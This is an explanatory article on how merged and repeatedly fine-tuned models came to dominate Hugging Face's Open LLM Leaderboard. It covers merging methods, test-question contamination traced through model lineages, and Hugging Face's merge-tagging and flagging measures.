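# Merged and repeatedly fine-tuned models on the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard

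## The leaderboard and how model merging works

The Open LLM Leaderboard was a public ranking of open language models, whose weights anyone can download. Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, ran it from 2023 to 2025. Version 1 put every model through the same tests and ranked the models by their average score. A harder version 2 replaced it in June 2024. From late 2023, many of the entries near the top came from people who had not trained a model from scratch. Some had merged the weights of two or more existing models into a new one. Others had fine-tuned, or further trained, a model that several people had already fine-tuned. Judging whether these models were better or only scored higher requires knowing how the leaderboard calculated its scores and what merging does to a neural network.

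### The six tests and the queue

The leaderboard started as an internal research project. Lead maintainer Clémentine Fourrier recalls in Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*, a mid-2024 podcast interview, that Hugging Face's reinforcement learning team wanted to compare its results with published ones but could not reproduce the published figures. Two team members, Edward Beeching and Lewis Tunstall, took the tests that nearly every paper reported, ran some models through them by hand and posted the results. The leaderboard quickly became popular with outside users, and after about six weeks Fourrier and the engineer Nathan Habib took over and rebuilt it as a proper service. The final form of version 1 had six tests, with all questions and answers public.

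| Test | What it asks |
|---|---|
| ARC | Grade-school science questions with several answers to choose from |
| HellaSwag | Which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday scene |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a popular falsehood, with true and false answers to tell apart |
| Winogrande | Which of two nouns fills the blank in a sentence, where grammar alone gives no help |
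| GSM8K | School arithmetic word problems, for which the model writes out a solution |

The average score was the mean of the six test results, each out of 100, so six extra points on any one test raised it by one point. The results were not adjusted for guessing, so a model answering at random scored about 50 on Winogrande and roughly zero on GSM8K. Hugging Face corrected for this only in version 2.

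On the five multiple-choice tests, the software scored a model on the probability it gave to each listed answer, which takes much less compute than having it write a response. These scores are sensitive to layout. When Fourrier's team tried several layouts of the same MMLU questions, leaving out the word "question" or putting the answer letters in parentheses, scores moved by as much as 30 points out of 100. This is a good argument for a central ranking, since Hugging Face ran every model through one fixed version of the same software, the evaluation harness of the research group EleutherAI. But part of any score still measured how well a model suited the layout. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the June 2024 post announcing version 2, reports that on GSM8K the software treated a colon as the end of the answer, so wordy models lost points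 and a few scored zero.

Anyone could submit a model, and Hugging Face evaluated it for free. The evaluations used spare time on the company's research cluster at the lowest priority, so any other job could displace them, and the queue stalled whenever the cluster was full. Fourrier put the public price of a comparable machine at about $100 an hour. Under version 2, a model with 7 billion parameters took about two hours and one with 70 billion took about twenty, so at that price the evaluations would have cost roughly $200 and $2,000. Hugging Face evaluated models in the order they were submitted, and users sometimes submitted many variants of a model at once.

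A high rank on the leaderboard was valuable. By June 2024 Hugging Face had evaluated over 7,400 models, and more than 2 million people had visited the leaderboard in ten months. Fourrier says that start-ups occasionally wrote to thank her team because a high rank had helped them raise funding. She doesn't name any of them, so it is hard to tell how common this was, but people clearly believed that a high rank could bring in money.

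### Base models, fine-tunes and leaked questions

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. The "7B" in a model's name means it has 7 billion parameters. A base model is trained from scratch on an enormous body of text, which few organisations can afford to do. Three that matter here are Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral AI, Yi-34B from the Chinese company 01.AI, and Meta's Llama 2.

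Fine-tuning is far cheaper than training a model from scratch. It continues training an existing model on a smaller dataset, such as questions paired with good answers, so that the model follows instructions instead of just continuing text. The result is called a fine-tune. Most fine-tunes on Hugging Face are free to download, so other people can fine-tune them again. After a few rounds, a model has a lineage of parent models and datasets that its latest author may only partly know.

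Much of this later fine-tuning used direct preference optimization, or DPO. Its training data are prompts that each come with a better answer and a worse one. Write π for the model in training and π₀ for a frozen copy of it from before the training began. For a prompt x with better answer y⁺ and worse answer y⁻, DPO adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

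Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model has to stay to its frozen copy. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. Older methods of learning from preferences first train a second model to grade answers, then have the main model write new answers for it to grade. DPO skips both steps, which is why hobbyists could afford it.

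Contamination means that the training data contains test questions, or close copies of them, so a model can score well because it has seen the answers. Hugging Face found that GSM8K and TruthfulQA questions in particular had ended up in some instruction datasets, and a person who downloads such a dataset, or a model trained on it, gets the test questions too without knowing it. Leaked TruthfulQA questions can easily raise a model's score when they are used for DPO. TruthfulQA compares the probabilities a model gives to true and false answers, and a DPO pair that marks the true answer to one of its questions as better and a false one as worse trains very nearly the same quantity.

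### Why the weights of two models can be combined

The idea of combining trained models is older than language models. Wolfe's *Model Merging* traces it to the mid-1990s. Surprisingly, it works even when applied directly to the models' weights. A merge of two 7-billion-parameter models combines each of the 7 billion weights in one with the weight at the same position in the other. The two models therefore need the same architecture, with the same number of layers and matching layer shapes.

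Sharing an architecture is not enough, though, if two models were trained from different random starting points. The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes. Unit 17 in one network therefore doesn't correspond to unit 17 in the other, and averaging their weights gives meaningless values. Some methods first reorder one network to match the other, but *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the most widely used merging software, notes that these methods have seen much less use and success.

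Fine-tunes of the same base avoid the problem because they inherit its ordering of the units, and fine-tuning barely moves them from it. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that the typical weight shifts by less than 0.002. Two fine-tunes of Mistral 7B therefore have very similar weights, and in practice the points on the straight line between them tend to be working models too. This is called linear mode connectivity. It has been observed in trained networks but isn't guaranteed for any particular pair.

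### SLERP

The obvious way to merge two neighbours is to average them. The most popular method in early 2024 was a variation on this, spherical linear interpolation or SLERP, which moves from one set of weights to the other along an arc. The user picks a number t between 0 (all first model) and 1 (all second). For weight vectors v₀ and v₁, tianpan.co's *Model Merging in Production* (2026) has the formula in this form:

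θ = arccos(v₀ · v₁)

result = [ sin((1−t)θ) / sin θ ] · v₀ + [ sin(tθ) / sin θ ] · v₁

The software goes through the model one block of weights at a time. It scales both vectors to length 1 and takes their dot product, which gives the angle θ between them. It then calculates the two fractions in the formula from θ and t, multiplies each original vector by its fraction, and adds the results.

The vectors v₀ = (1, 0) and v₁ = (0, 1) are at right angles and have length 1. Halfway between them, both fractions are sin 45° / sin 90° = 0.71, so SLERP gives (0.71, 0.71), which also has length 1. Plain averaging gives (0.5, 0.5), which points the same way but has a length of only 0.71. The usual argument for SLERP is that it keeps the length, since shorter vectors mean weaker signals through the network.

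The argument is weaker for the models that people actually merged, because two fine-tunes of one base share nearly all of their weights and the angle between them is much smaller than 90°. At 10°, a halfway merge multiplies each model's weights by 0.502, compared with 0.5 for an average. The software switches to straight-line blending when two vectors are almost parallel.

The results from Goddard and colleagues support this. They merged Meditron-7B, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on medical text, with Meta's chat version of Llama 2, and tested the merged models on three medical and three general benchmarks. SLERP and plain averaging scored within half a point of each other on all six. Both merges also beat both parents on every benchmark. On MMLU, for instance, the averaged model scored 48.4, the chat model 46.4 and Meditron 33.1. This is only one pair of parents, but it shows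 that a merge can outscore its parents without anyone having leaked a test, so a jump in score after merging doesn't prove cheating.

SLERP takes only two models. To combine more, people merged the merges.

### Task arithmetic and DARE

Task arithmetic has no such limit. It starts from the base model and treats whatever a fine-tune changed as a thing that one can add. For fine-tunes θ₁, θ₂ and so on of one base:

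θ_merged = θ_base + λ · [ (θ₁ − θ_base) + (θ₂ − θ_base) + … ]

The scaling factor λ sets how strongly the changes affect the merged weight. If a weight is 0.500 in the base, 0.502 in one fine-tune and 0.499 in another, the differences are +0.002 and −0.001. With λ = 1 the merged weight is 0.501. With λ = 0.5 it is 0.5005, the average of the two fine-tunes, so averaging is a special case of this method.

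Yu and colleagues tried this on WizardLM-13B, a Llama 2 fine-tune for following instructions, and WizardMath-13B, one for mathematics. On GSM8K, WizardLM scored 2.2, WizardMath 64.2 and their merge 66.3. The merge nearly matched WizardLM on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following (67.0 against 67.2), but did worse on the HumanEval programming test (28.7 against 36.6). When the researchers added a third fine-tune, for code, the GSM8K score fell to 58.5.

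Losses like these may come from interference, where one fine-tune increases a weight, the other decreases it, and part of what each had learned cancels out. A method called TIES reduces this by discarding the smallest changes, determining whether the remaining changes to each weight are mostly increases or decreases, and averaging only those that go in that direction.

DARE, which Yu and colleagues introduced, instead thins out the differences at random before merging. It sets a share p of each fine-tune's differences to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1−p). With p = 0.3, the remaining differences grow by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Ten differences of 0.001 each, which add up to 0.01, become three zeros and seven values of 0.00143, which still add up to about 0.01. Because each difference survives with probability 1−p, the rescaling keeps the input to the next layer the same on average.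 The thinning also means that two fine-tunes change fewer of the same weights. Yu and colleagues used p = 0.3 and λ = 0.8 for a 7-billion-parameter merge that they entered on the leaderboard, so each surviving difference was added at 0.8 × 1.43 = 1.14 times its original size.

The researchers found that they could often discard 90% of the differences between the fine-tuned and base weights with little loss in performance, and 99% for a 70-billion-parameter model. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly unlocks abilities the base model already has. This fits with how little the weights move, but it is a little stronger than the evidence supports, because a change can be easy to compress and still contain something new, such as the answers to a test.

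The method fails when the differences are large. WizardCoder-Python-13B is built on Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens (word fragments) of mostly code. When Yu and colleagues measured WizardCoder's differences from Llama 2 instead of from Code Llama, and dropped a tenth of them, its HumanEval score fell from 63.4 to zero. Meditron had also been through long extra training, which may explain why a merge that used DARE with TIES in the medical experiment scored only 41.2 on MMLU, 7 points below the plain average.

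DARE also did little for task arithmetic in cases where task arithmetic worked. The merge of WizardLM and WizardMath scored 66.3 on GSM8K with or without DARE. DARE helped TIES more, raising the same pair's score from 15.8 to 36.2, but this was still far below the task arithmetic score. The more elaborate methods were therefore not reliably better than averaging, and anyone choosing between them had little basis for the choice except trying them and comparing scores.

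### Moerges and stacked layers

Unlike the methods so far, which give a model of the same size as its parents, a moerge gives a bigger one. The name plays on "mixture of experts", a design in which each layer holds several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each piece of text to one or two of them. Developers normally train the experts and the router together, but a moerge uses blocks from finished models as its experts and takes its remaining parts from one of those models. Combining two Mistral-sized models this way gives a model of about 13 billion parameters.

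The router is harder to set up than the experts because nobody has trained it. Goddard and colleagues offer two solutions. The user can write a few sample prompts for each expert, and the software then sets up the router to send text to the expert whose prompts produce similar internal activity. The router can also start out random, which makes sense mainly if the user plans to train the model afterwards.

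People also stacked layers from one or more models to make a deeper network. Goliath-120b combines layers from two 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. SOLAR-10.7B was also built by stacking layers, but it was then trained further and became a popular base model.

### What mergekit changed

Most of this had existed in research papers for a year or more. It reached the leaderboard through mergekit, a free program by Charles Goddard, who later worked at the company Arcee. Users define a merge in a short text file, without writing code. The file names the parent models, the method and a few settings, and other people can copy it, change a line and run it again.

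The program needs very little hardware because it never loads whole models. It loads one block of weights at a time from each parent, combines them and saves the result. It can run on a laptop without a graphics processor, and according to the *mergekit* documentation, 8 GB of graphics memory is enough for a faster run. Merging involves no training, so it needs no training data.

Merging models with mergekit takes little work, as Maxime Labonne's *LLM 模型融合实践指南* shows. It is the Chinese edition of a January 2024 tutorial that did much to explain the tool. Its SLERP recipe is sixteen lines long and varies t with depth in the network, so that the attention parts of the first layers come from one parent and those of the last layers from the other, with the opposite pattern for the rest of each layer. Labonne uses the same values for two different pairs of models and gives no reason for them.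 The merge takes about ten minutes, including downloads. *Mearge LLMs with mergekit*, ssawant's near copy of the tutorial in English, includes the log of a similar merge on Google's hosted notebook service, where the merging step took under five minutes. Labonne's script then writes the model's description page, including the list of parents and the label "merge", and uploads everything to Hugging Face.

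Users could then submit the merged model to the leaderboard, which also evaluated it for free. Making a new entry now took a few minutes of editing instead of days of work with a dataset and rented processors, while the possible reward was the same. The models that already ranked highest were the natural choice of parents.

Labonne did that, and the merge in the tutorial became the best 7-billion-parameter model on the leaderboard. Labonne thought it was safe to assume the model was contaminated, because some of the models it descended from had probably been trained on the test questions. Anything a model memorises during fine-tuning is stored in the differences between its weights and the base model's, and a merge includes a share of those differences from every parent. Labonne advised anyone who wanted a good model, not just a high rank, to merge only models that were not themselves merges.

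## How merges and repeated fine-tunes filled the top ranks

In late 2023, the quickest way up the leaderboard was to start from the models already at the top. A user merged two high-scoring models of the same size, perhaps added a short round of DPO, and submitted the result. If it took the lead, other users could merge it in turn. One participant in the leaderboard forum discussion *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* said that by December people were merging merges, and that some entries combined eight or more models. Most of these models were versions of Mistral 7B, which one person could fine-tune on a single graphics processor.

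### From una-cybertron to NeuralMarcoro14

The table follows one lineage through five weeks. Each model descends from the one in the row above.

| Model | Date | How its author made it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| una-cybertron-7b-v2 | 5 December 2023 | Fine-tune of Mistral 7B | 69.67 |
| MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling | 7 December 2023 | Two SLERP merges in a row, adding MetaMath-Mistral-7B and then Starling-LM-7B-alpha | 71.35 |
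| Marcoroni-7B-v3 | By 10 December 2023 | DPO | – |
| Marcoro14-7B-slerp | 29 December 2023 | SLERP merge with Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1 | 73.01 |
| NeuralMarcoro14-7B | By 8 January 2024 | DPO | 73.58 |

Mistral 7B averaged 60.97. *Model Card for una-cybertron-7b-v2-bf16* (Xavier M., 2023) reports that version 2 of una-cybertron ranked first among 7-billion-parameter models and eighth among models of all sizes. Version 1 had taken first place three days earlier, with an average of 69.43. Xavier M., who posts as fblgit, trained both versions with ordinary fine-tuning, DPO and an unpublished method called UNA.

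Within two days, a user called Q-bert merged una-cybertron with MetaMath-Mistral-7B, a fine-tune for mathematics, to make *MetaMath-Cybertron*. Q-bert then merged that model with the chat model Starling to make *MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling*. From una-cybertron to this second merge, the GSM8K score rose from 55.0 to 71.5, which added 2.7 points to the average. TruthfulQA fell from 64.6 to 55.9, and the average rose by 1.7 points overall. GSM8K accounts for two thirds of the increase in the average from una-cybertron to NeuralMarcoro14.

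An account named AIDC-ai-business released Marcoroni-7B-v3, which has since disappeared from Hugging Face, so the table has no score for it. TheBloke was uploading converted copies by 10 December (*Marcoroni-7B-v3-GGUF*, 2023). By 12 December, viethq188 had merged the model with its own parent and added DPO to make *viethq188/Rabbit-7B-v2-DPO-Chat* (2023). Another merge of Marcoroni, *cookinai/CatMacaroni-Slerp*, held first place among 7-billion-parameter models on 20 December.

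The merge in Labonne's tutorial, Marcoro14-7B-slerp, also used Marcoroni. The hosting company Featherless dates it to 29 December in *Marcoro14-7B-slerp* (2023), and mlabonne's own page of the same name gives its average as 73.01. Labonne then ran 200 steps of DPO on the merge, with 16 pairs of answers per step, to make *NeuralMarcoro14-7B*. ARC rose by 1.6 points and TruthfulQA by 2.1, while the other four tests moved by less than half a point each. These gains put the model first among 7-billion-parameter models on 8 January. Nine days later, decruz (2024), in *Model Card for decruz07/kellemar-DPO-Orca-Distilled-7B*, claimed a top-five place for a different 200-step DPO run on the same merge, with a score of 73.71.

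Marcoroni had many other descendants. In *Flagging models with incorrect tags*, the volunteer adamo1139 listed thirteen models that came from merges but lacked the merge tag. Six of them descend from Marcoroni-7B-v3, and three descend from MistralTrix-v1, which is a fine-tune of a merge.

### SOLAR merges and Yi moerges

People did the same with SOLAR-10.7B, the stacked model from the company Upstage. LMCocktail-10.7B, also on adamo1139's list, is a merge of Upstage's instruction-tuned SOLAR and meow, a fine-tune of that same SOLAR model. Both parents of SolarM-SakuraSolar-SLERP were already merges.

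The successful entries based on Yi-34B were moerges (mixture-of-experts merges), such as cloudyu's Yi-34Bx2-MoE-60B. The user who opened the discussion *Merge tags for MoE models* implied that the top three models had all been made by combining models without additional training. When another user in that discussion filtered the leaderboard to show only pretrained models, untagged entries still dominated it, most of them moerges built from Yi, SOLAR or Mistral models.

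### How TruthfulQA questions got into the models

UltraFeedback and Nectar are large datasets of ranked answers, the kind of data DPO needs, and both contain prompts from TruthfulQA. natolambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, had already reported the UltraFeedback problem in *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*. He warned that it probably gave models an unrealistic boost, and named Zephyr-7b-beta, one of Hugging Face's own models, among those trained on the data. The maintainers asked for a list of affected models and closed the report when nobody supplied one.

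Nectar has 183,000 prompts, each with seven responses from various models, according to The Decoder's *Starling 7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*. Training on Nectar exposes a model to TruthfulQA questions with better and worse answers to them, though not necessarily the answers listed in the test.

In December 2023 the user HDiffusion went through the top 20 and found ten models that seemed to trace back to one of these datasets. Two were cleared. Upstage had trained its instruction-tuned SOLAR on a copy of UltraFeedback from which the Allen Institute had removed the TruthfulQA prompts, and meow was a fine-tune of that model. The other eight were probably LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO, which viethq188 had trained on Nectar, and seven models made from it, though HDiffusion relied on memory for two of the seven because their pages were gone. Hugging Face staff then tested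 the reported models with a tool still in development and found them contaminated on at least TruthfulQA.

The people making these models often didn't know what had gone into them. CultriX, a self-described amateur, made MistralTrix-v1 with about an hour of DPO on somebody else's merge. In a forum discussion about flagging the model, a user called kno10 traced its lineage back through four other models to LeoScorpius and Nectar. CultriX admitted having had no idea, and wondered how many other models on the leaderboard would turn out the same way. One step in the trace is weak, because the merge used quantum-v0.01 and the evidence concerns quantum-dpo-v0.1. Fourrier couldn't find out why Hugging Face had flagged quantum-v0.01. CultriX also pointed out that the parent merge did well on a separate set of benchmarks without GSM8K, but that set includes TruthfulQA, so a TruthfulQA leak would raise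 its score there too.

### What is known about the Marcoroni line

Starling is the only documented source of TruthfulQA prompts in the Marcoroni line. Its makers trained it on Nectar, which contains those prompts, and Q-bert merged it into the line on 7 December. But the merged model scored almost 9 points lower on TruthfulQA than una-cybertron, so the leak did not produce a high score at that step.

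Users also suspected una-cybertron, with less reason. *Model Card for una-cybertron-7b-v1* lists the original UltraFeedback data, which includes TruthfulQA prompts. But the line descends from version 2, and the *una-cybertron-7b-v2-bf16* page lists the cleaned copy. Version 2 also scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA (64.6 against 63.3). Earlier training on the prompts could still have affected version 2 if fblgit trained it starting from version 1, but neither page mentions this.

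Most of the suspicion fell on Marcoroni-7B-v3. The user rishiraj wrote a short history, *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, which treats Marcoroni as a contaminated model that the maintainers missed and that then spread through other people's merges. HDiffusion, who also found the model very suspicious, replied that Hugging Face had flagged only version 3 of una-cybertron, not version 2 or Marcoroni. The main evidence was that Marcoroni scored 5 points higher on TruthfulQA than its parent after a DPO run that nobody could explain. Labonne's 200 steps of DPO added 2.1 points with a dataset not mentioned in any of these complaints, so one user went too far in calling such a jump impossible. A 5-point gain is still a good reason to look at the training data, but nobody could do so because the model had been deleted and its data was unknown.

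The big rise in GSM8K scores came from MetaMath. In *Discussion thread*, which clefourrier opened for debate about model scores, the user Mihaiii ran a contamination detector on MetaMath-Mistral-7B and got 0.96. According to the tool's documentation, a score above 0.85 strongly suggests that a model has trained on the test. But a model that Mihaiii did not suspect scored 0.80, so the detector barely separates the two.

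Fourrier had a better argument about MetaMath, many of whose problems are reworded GSM8K questions. Another user assumed that these questions came from GSM8K's official training set, which anyone may use. Fourrier answered that LMSYS researchers had found some test questions to be rewordings of training questions, so MetaMath could still contain test material. Practising on thousands of reworded problems is also a normal way to get better at arithmetic, so some of the 16-point rise is probably real, but the leaderboard score doesn't measure how much.

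### Garrulus and Turdus

In January 2024, Daniel Devatman Hromada openly and deliberately contaminated a model, using hardware at the Berlin University of the Arts. Hromada made *UDKai_Garrulus* by training NeuralMarcoro14-7B with two passes of DPO on slightly modified Winogrande questions, which took a few minutes on one GPU. It became the first 7-billion-parameter model to average more than 75, a total gain of at least 8.5 points across the six tests.

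*udkai_Turdus* (Hromada, 2024) describes a milder version, with a single pass over about 1,200 Winogrande items, and gives the results on the five other tests. The Winogrande score rose, as expected, but Hromada was surprised that the ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA scores rose too.

| Model | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralMarcoro14-7B | 71.42 | 87.59 | 64.84 | 65.64 | 70.74 | 72.05 |
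| Turdus | 73.38 | 88.56 | 64.52 | 67.11 | 67.70 | 72.25 |
| Change | +1.96 | +0.97 | −0.32 | +1.47 | −3.04 | +0.21 |

Hromada asked readers to consider the higher mean before they reported the model for contamination. This is a weak defence because the mean rose by only 0.2 points. The una-cybertron page by fblgit lists standard errors of about 1.4 points for a single ARC score and 1.5 for TruthfulQA. Part of this error cancels out when two similar models answer the same questions, but a change of 0.2 in one training run is too small to count as an improvement. The largest change in the table is a 3-point loss on GSM8K.

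All of these tests except GSM8K are multiple-choice. DPO on Winogrande trains a model to give the right option more probability than the wrong one, and some of that may carry over to other multiple-choice tests without improving the model's understanding. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and it doesn't account for the slight fall in the MMLU score. Practice on common-sense questions may also have helped a little with other common-sense questions, which was closer to Hromada's own view.

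Either way, Turdus gained two points on ARC from 1,200 questions in a different test. This undermines fblgit's argument, made in the discussion of rishiraj's history, that a few leaked GSM8K questions can't add two points to ARC and that the rising ARC scores must therefore come from real improvement.

Other users started merging Garrulus and Turdus right away, although Hromada had openly described both as contaminated. In *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, MichaelKarpe listed merges from at least seven accounts. For example, Garrulus was a parent of NexoNimbus-7B, which was itself a parent of test2_3. One account, leveldevai, was merging its own Turdus merges. MichaelKarpe found that every 7-billion-parameter model ranked above Labonne's NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated. NeuralBeagle14 was not a clean reference point either, because it descended from Marcoroni through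 Marcoro14-7B-slerp.

### supermario

In a research paper, Yu and colleagues used DARE to merge Turdus with NeuralBeagle14-7B and called the result supermario_v1. The two parents were closely related, since both go back to Marcoro14-7B-slerp. Yu and colleagues describe both as descendants of Beagle14-7B, but according to Hromada's page, Turdus came from NeuralMarcoro14-7B.

The leaderboard had no results for Turdus, so Yu and colleagues compared their merge, supermario_v1, with Beagle14-7B instead. The merge averaged 74.85 and Beagle14-7B 74.76. The merge scored 3 points higher on Winogrande, the test that Hromada had trained Turdus on, but averaged 72.69 on the other five tests, against 73.18 for Beagle14-7B. Its whole lead therefore comes from the one test with known, deliberate contamination, which the paper does not mention.

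The researchers' second merge, supermario_v2, did better, averaging 75.49. This was only 0.2 points more than one of its parents, WestSeverus-7B-DPO-v2, but it ranked first among 7-billion-parameter models in late January 2024. The paper presents this rank as a success for DARE. No leak comparable to the one in Turdus is documented here, but adamo1139 had named an earlier WestSeverus model as a likely case of hidden merging or contamination. That model's page didn't explain how it was made.

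### Complaints

Many regular users of the leaderboard thought the ranking had stopped making sense. Merges of 7-billion-parameter models ranked above Llama 2 70B, which is ten times as large, and above Mixtral, Mistral AI's much bigger mixture-of-experts model. One user in Fourrier's thread downloaded the seventh-place model, a merge of Marcoroni and go-bruins, and reported that it couldn't follow the most basic instructions. But another user, who wanted chat partners for fantasy games, preferred go-bruins to every larger model they had tried, contaminated or not. A newer small model can beat an older large one, so size alone doesn't prove that a ranking is wrong, but few people in these discussions believed that a lead of several points reflected better general ability.

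People who trained their own models had a different complaint. In *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models*, ajibawa-2023 wrote that fine-tuning a model properly took a lot of work, and that soon afterwards somebody would merge it with others and rank above it. The teams behind models such as OpenChat and Starling got little visibility, even though many of the leading merges contained their work. But one participant asked why people shouldn't build a better model on someone else's if they could, and another said that merging two good fine-tunes with different weaknesses usually gave a better model.

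The number of entries drew less sympathy. Phil337, who tested many of these models by hand, complained about people who released versions 1, 2 and 3 within days of each other to gain a fraction of a point. The first two versions of una-cybertron came out three days apart, and their scores differed by about a quarter of a point. fblgit was relaxed about the competition, and wrote that it was enough to apply UNA to the next great model "and we are back on top.. as usual". A thread on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers, was titled "Open LLM Leaderboard is disgusting".

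MichaelKarpe compared the ranking to a data science competition in which someone had leaked the test set, and worried that Labonne's popular teaching materials had led many people to build on contaminated models. Labonne agreed, writing in the discussion of rishiraj's history, "I'm embarrassed I inadvertently spread contaminated models", and thought that Hugging Face should flag all of them, including Labonne's own. Labonne had already started again with Darewin-7B, a model built from cleaner parents. yam-peleg, who also made high-scoring 7-billion-parameter models, asked Hugging Face to suspend their scores until someone had checked them for contamination.

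## How Hugging Face tagged, hid and flagged merges

In December 2023, ajibawa-2023 asked for a separate leaderboard for merges. Hugging Face declined because some merges were of high quality and could "really bring something to the table". But the maintainers agreed that the leaderboard would be more useful if it showed different models by default, and they suggested making merges a category within the same ranking.

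### The merge tag and the default filters

The category depended on a merge tag in each model's metadata, which let the leaderboard show which entries were merges. A Hugging Face employee, davanstrien, started adding the tag to models on the site, and anyone who found an untagged merge could propose the same edit. The maintainers also wanted to know each model's level, counting a base model as 0 and adding 1 for every later fine-tune or merge, but they had no good way to work it out.

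Phil337 had asked for much stricter rules, under which visitors would at first see only base models and their direct fine-tunes. Anyone who failed to label a merge, even by accident, could lose the model, get a warning and be temporarily banned from uploading. Hugging Face relied on good faith instead. Phil337 called the tag a good start but expected it to make no real difference, since authors could leave it off and visitors couldn't yet filter by it.

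Filters soon followed, and the maintainers described two of them in *Merge tags for MoE models*. One hid merges and moerges by default. The other let visitors hide trained mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral, which were visible by default.

The default filter hid models whose metadata included the merge tag, but authors controlled that metadata and could keep a merge in the default ranking by omitting the tag. This put authors who labelled their merges honestly at a disadvantage, so Hugging Face began to flag merges that lacked the tag.

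### What counted as a merge

Fourrier and the volunteer adamo1139 shared this work, and adamo1139 set out their working definition of a merge in *Flagging models with incorrect tags*. A merge combined several models without preserving their individual weights, though some cases were harder to decide.

| How the author made the model | Merge tag needed? |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned somebody else's merge | Yes |
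| Built a moerge with a merge among its experts | Yes, plus the tag "moe" |
| Used merging methods without combining different models' weights | No, but "moe" if it was a mixture of experts |

A fine-tune of a merge counted as a merge, so every later model in the lineage needed the tag. For example, Neuronovo-7B-v0.3 was the third successive fine-tune of a merge, and adamo1139 still reported it. A long chain of fine-tunes with no merge in it needed no tag, although its training data could be just as hard to trace.

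The definition also fitted moerges badly. A moerge built from ordinary fine-tunes keeps their weights intact as experts, so it needed only the "moe" tag. A trained model like Mixtral could have the same tag, even though the default filter was supposed to hide the moerge and show Mixtral.

### Enforcement by hand

To find untagged merges, adamo1139 traced lineages by hand from what authors had written about their models. The method was limited by the records those authors had kept. For instance, Lelantos-DPO-7B was a fine-tune of a merge, and adamo1139 could name only two of the models in that merge.

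An author could clear a flag by adding the tag and waiting about an hour for the leaderboard to update. If the flag was still there, the author could ask Fourrier to remove it. The model then moved from the flagged entries to the merges. This removed the accusation, but the model stayed out of the visible ranking because the leaderboard hid both groups by default.

The rule also applied to models older than the tag. In *False Flagging*, Walmart-the-bag protested that people had accused Misted-7B's author of removing the tag, even though the model predated it. The maintainers replied that the model's page described a SLERP merge of two Mistral fine-tunes, and that they would gladly lift the flag once the metadata matched. They were right that the model was a merge, but its author had not hidden anything.

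Some flags were wrong. Hugging Face flagged SUS-Chat-34B as an unlabelled merge, though a member of the model's team said it was a direct fine-tune of Yi-34B. It also wrongly flagged two of adamo1139's own Yi-34B fine-tunes and Mistral AI's official Mixtral Instruct. The volunteer suspected a faulty script at Hugging Face. These models stayed flagged because, as Fourrier had told adamo1139, the leaderboard had no function yet for removing mistaken flags. They were worse off than real merges, whose authors could at least add the missing tag.

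Even a correct tag didn't always work. In *Please add merge tag*, a user accused a model's author of passing off a merge as a pretrained model. The author replied that the model already had the merge tag and two related ones. The user apologised and reported the problem on the leaderboard's forum.

By then the volunteer adamo1139 had noticed that some authors were avoiding detection by disclosing nothing. The maker of WestLake-7B-v2 gave no concrete information about its dataset and dismissed questions by calling the work "proprietary" and "novel". adamo1139 suspected that this model was contaminated too. A secret dataset is not evidence of contamination, but it makes the suspicion impossible to check, and adamo1139 expected the leaderboard to become unreliable again if Hugging Face allowed such secrecy.

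Fourrier agreed this was a problem. The leaderboard already required certain metadata and a description page of a minimum length, but she hadn't found a good way to demand more. She thought the main cause was that big developers were sharing less and less about their own models, so hobbyists felt they didn't have to share either.

### Contamination flags

A merge with correct metadata could still be contaminated with test questions. Hugging Face used a separate flag for contamination and relied on users to report suspicious models. The *FAQ* for version 1 also allowed users to report models copied from others without credit. Each flag had a discussion where the model's author could contest it.

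The maintainers kept the flagged models in a list in the leaderboard's code and edited it by hand. For example, Habib's code change *flag model* added one line with the name of the merge behind MistralTrix-v1 and a link to a discussion. In *Dataset for models confirmed to have training data contaminated with evaluation data*, CoreyMorris asked for a public dataset of contaminated models, and the maintainers pointed to this list. They didn't want to process reports automatically, because people could then flag a competitor's model.

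Users asked why Hugging Face didn't test every model for contamination. The maintainers explained in *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* that the detector needed detailed outputs that the leaderboard had not saved, so they would have had to run all the models again. Fourrier called contamination detection an open research problem.

The detector was also unreliable. It had barely distinguished MetaMath-Mistral-7B from a model nobody suspected, and Fourrier told users in clefourrier's discussion thread that its threshold for contamination was "quite empirical". The tool compared a suspect model with a reference model, such as its base model, and the user killawhale2 pointed out that changing the reference changed the results quite a bit. The test was therefore least dependable for merges with an unclear lineage, which had caused most of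 the complaints, because nobody knew which reference to use for them.

If every model listed its parents, killawhale2 also noted, Hugging Face could test a handful of popular models and trace their descendants instead of testing every suspicious model separately.

Without such records, the flags covered only what users happened to find. HDiffusion's original list was limited to models in the top 20 with traceable roots, so an author who documented a model's parents was easier to catch than one who didn't. A flag on a parent also didn't automatically apply to the models made from it. A user had to report trinity-medium separately, and its creator hadn't known that its parent was flagged. Another author, Fredithefish, found out about a flagged parent while a merge was still waiting for evaluation and asked how to withdraw it.

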